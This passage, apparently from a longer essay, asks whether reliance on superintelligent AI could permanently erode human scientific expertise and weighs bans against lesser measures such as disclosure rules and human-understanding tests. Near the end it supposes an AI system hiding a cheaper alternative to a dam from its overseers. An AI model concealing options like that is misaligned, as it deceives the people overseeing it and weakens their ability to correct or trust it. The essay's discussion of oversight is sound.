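| 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

A community whose stock of knowledge falls to 70 will recover without help, but one that falls to 50 will keep losing knowledge until almost none is left, unless something makes people start learning again. Acemoglu and colleagues propose the temporary moratorium to get people learning again and raise the stock above the tipping point. Even a collapse that would not reverse on its own may therefore be reversible.

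Expertise is harder to restore in reality than in a model. If a field has 1,000 specialists spread evenly across 40-year careers and stops training new ones, 25 will retire each year. After 30 years, 250 will be left to teach a new generation, and after 40 years there will be none. Park points out that the books would remain, but that nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching recordings of it.

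Even then, people might be able to learn the subject again. They first worked it out without a teacher, and a superintelligence that taught well could make relearning it much quicker. Alper and colleagues warn that a broader understanding of mathematics "may be permanently lost", but they don't explain what would make the loss permanent. Jeannot fears a dependency with "no obvious exit", in which people need AI to explain theories as well as to find them. But every student depends on a teacher at first, and stops needing one if the teaching succeeds.

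The loss would probably become permanent only if the last experts were gone and the superintelligence could not or would not teach their successors, or if people lost the power to change course, for instance because hospitals and power stations could no longer run without the system. Failing to understand discoveries that no human mind could ever follow would not be a loss, because people never had that understanding.

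There is still a good argument for waiting. A later generation could lift a ban on superintelligence, but it might not be able to remove a superintelligence that everything depended on. While AI systems are still weaker, people could find out how well AI explanations teach and whether students keep entering the sciences. This argument weakens as people learn the answers, and if superintelligence could cure diseases, people would die of them during the delay. Someone who argues for never building superintelligence would have to know that no future system could teach well enough and that no future institution could keep human expertise alive, and nobody has evidence for that.

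### What lesser measures could do

Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two parts for deciding when researchers may hand a task to AI:

1. **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without relying on the AI, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

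Under this test, AI could do most of the work of checking whether a result can be reproduced, if the researchers already understood the result. But researchers could not adopt a method just because an AI had chosen it. Students would do their own research until they were competent, and only then hand parts of it to AI.

Nobody can see whether a researcher had an idea before or after asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore test what people can explain, in oral examinations, job talks and replies to referees, and would mostly avoid rules about private habits. Such tests would make it hard for a community to lose its skills without noticing, at least if its members wanted to know.

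Separate labels for verified and understood findings would show where understanding was missing. Researchers would have to disclose in their papers when they relied on a finding nobody understood. For example, a mathematician who relied on the Riemann hypothesis would have to mention that nobody could yet explain the hardest part of its proof. Funders would also give priority to explaining findings that many other findings depended on.

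Labels don't explain anything by themselves, and AI companies could ignore them. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their recommendations are "not sufficient" for this reason. They also oppose blanket bans on AI in research because they think bans would rule out legitimate uses and lead people to hide other uses.

The Leiden Declaration has the same weakness, though it has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and take full responsibility for their arguments, and mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication. Organisations might also require a human description of the central arguments that an AI has found. These rules could keep an unexplained proof out of a journal but could not stop a company from announcing it elsewhere. The declaration was already in place when OpenAI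 released its hundreds of papers in October, and when the Riemann proof appeared without a paper. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and call on governments to regulate the industry.

Paying people to digest AI results would help even if companies ignored every academic rule, as long as the companies published their results. Money need not be the main obstacle, since Harris calculates that the market value of the companies working on AI mathematics would pay for 200 doctorates a year for 500 years. But a company could keep a valuable drug design or material secret, and then nobody outside the company could digest the result.

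Weinreich doubts that digesting AI-written proofs would give people a worthwhile role. He compares it to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, without understanding either game. Weinreich thinks people who pass on AI-written explanations of these proofs would be in much the same position. The comparison is fair for someone who only forwards the explanations, but someone who can answer new questions about a proof has learned something the novice hasn't.

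Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, want people to keep AI itself intelligible. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their warning that the technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. They think even partial understanding can be enough for meaningful oversight. If so, people might discover that a system was hiding the cheaper alternative to the dam, even if they could not follow all its reasoning. They would still need a separate explanation of its discoveries, because people can have good reason to trust a system without understanding what it has found.

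Keeping AI intelligible would also require cooperation from the companies that build it. Park wants public institutions with their own access to the most capable models, so that their judgments don't depend on what companies choose to reveal. Companies might refuse to give that access too, unless the law required it.

Companies could ignore all the voluntary measures, which is the best argument that only a ban would work. But they could also ignore a ban unless governments enforced it. A government strong enough to stop every company from building superintelligence could presumably force companies to publish their proofs, pay for explanations and release results no faster than people could examine them. A ban might be easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for enormous data centres, whereas to check whether a scientific community understands its results, they would have to question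 its members, field by field.
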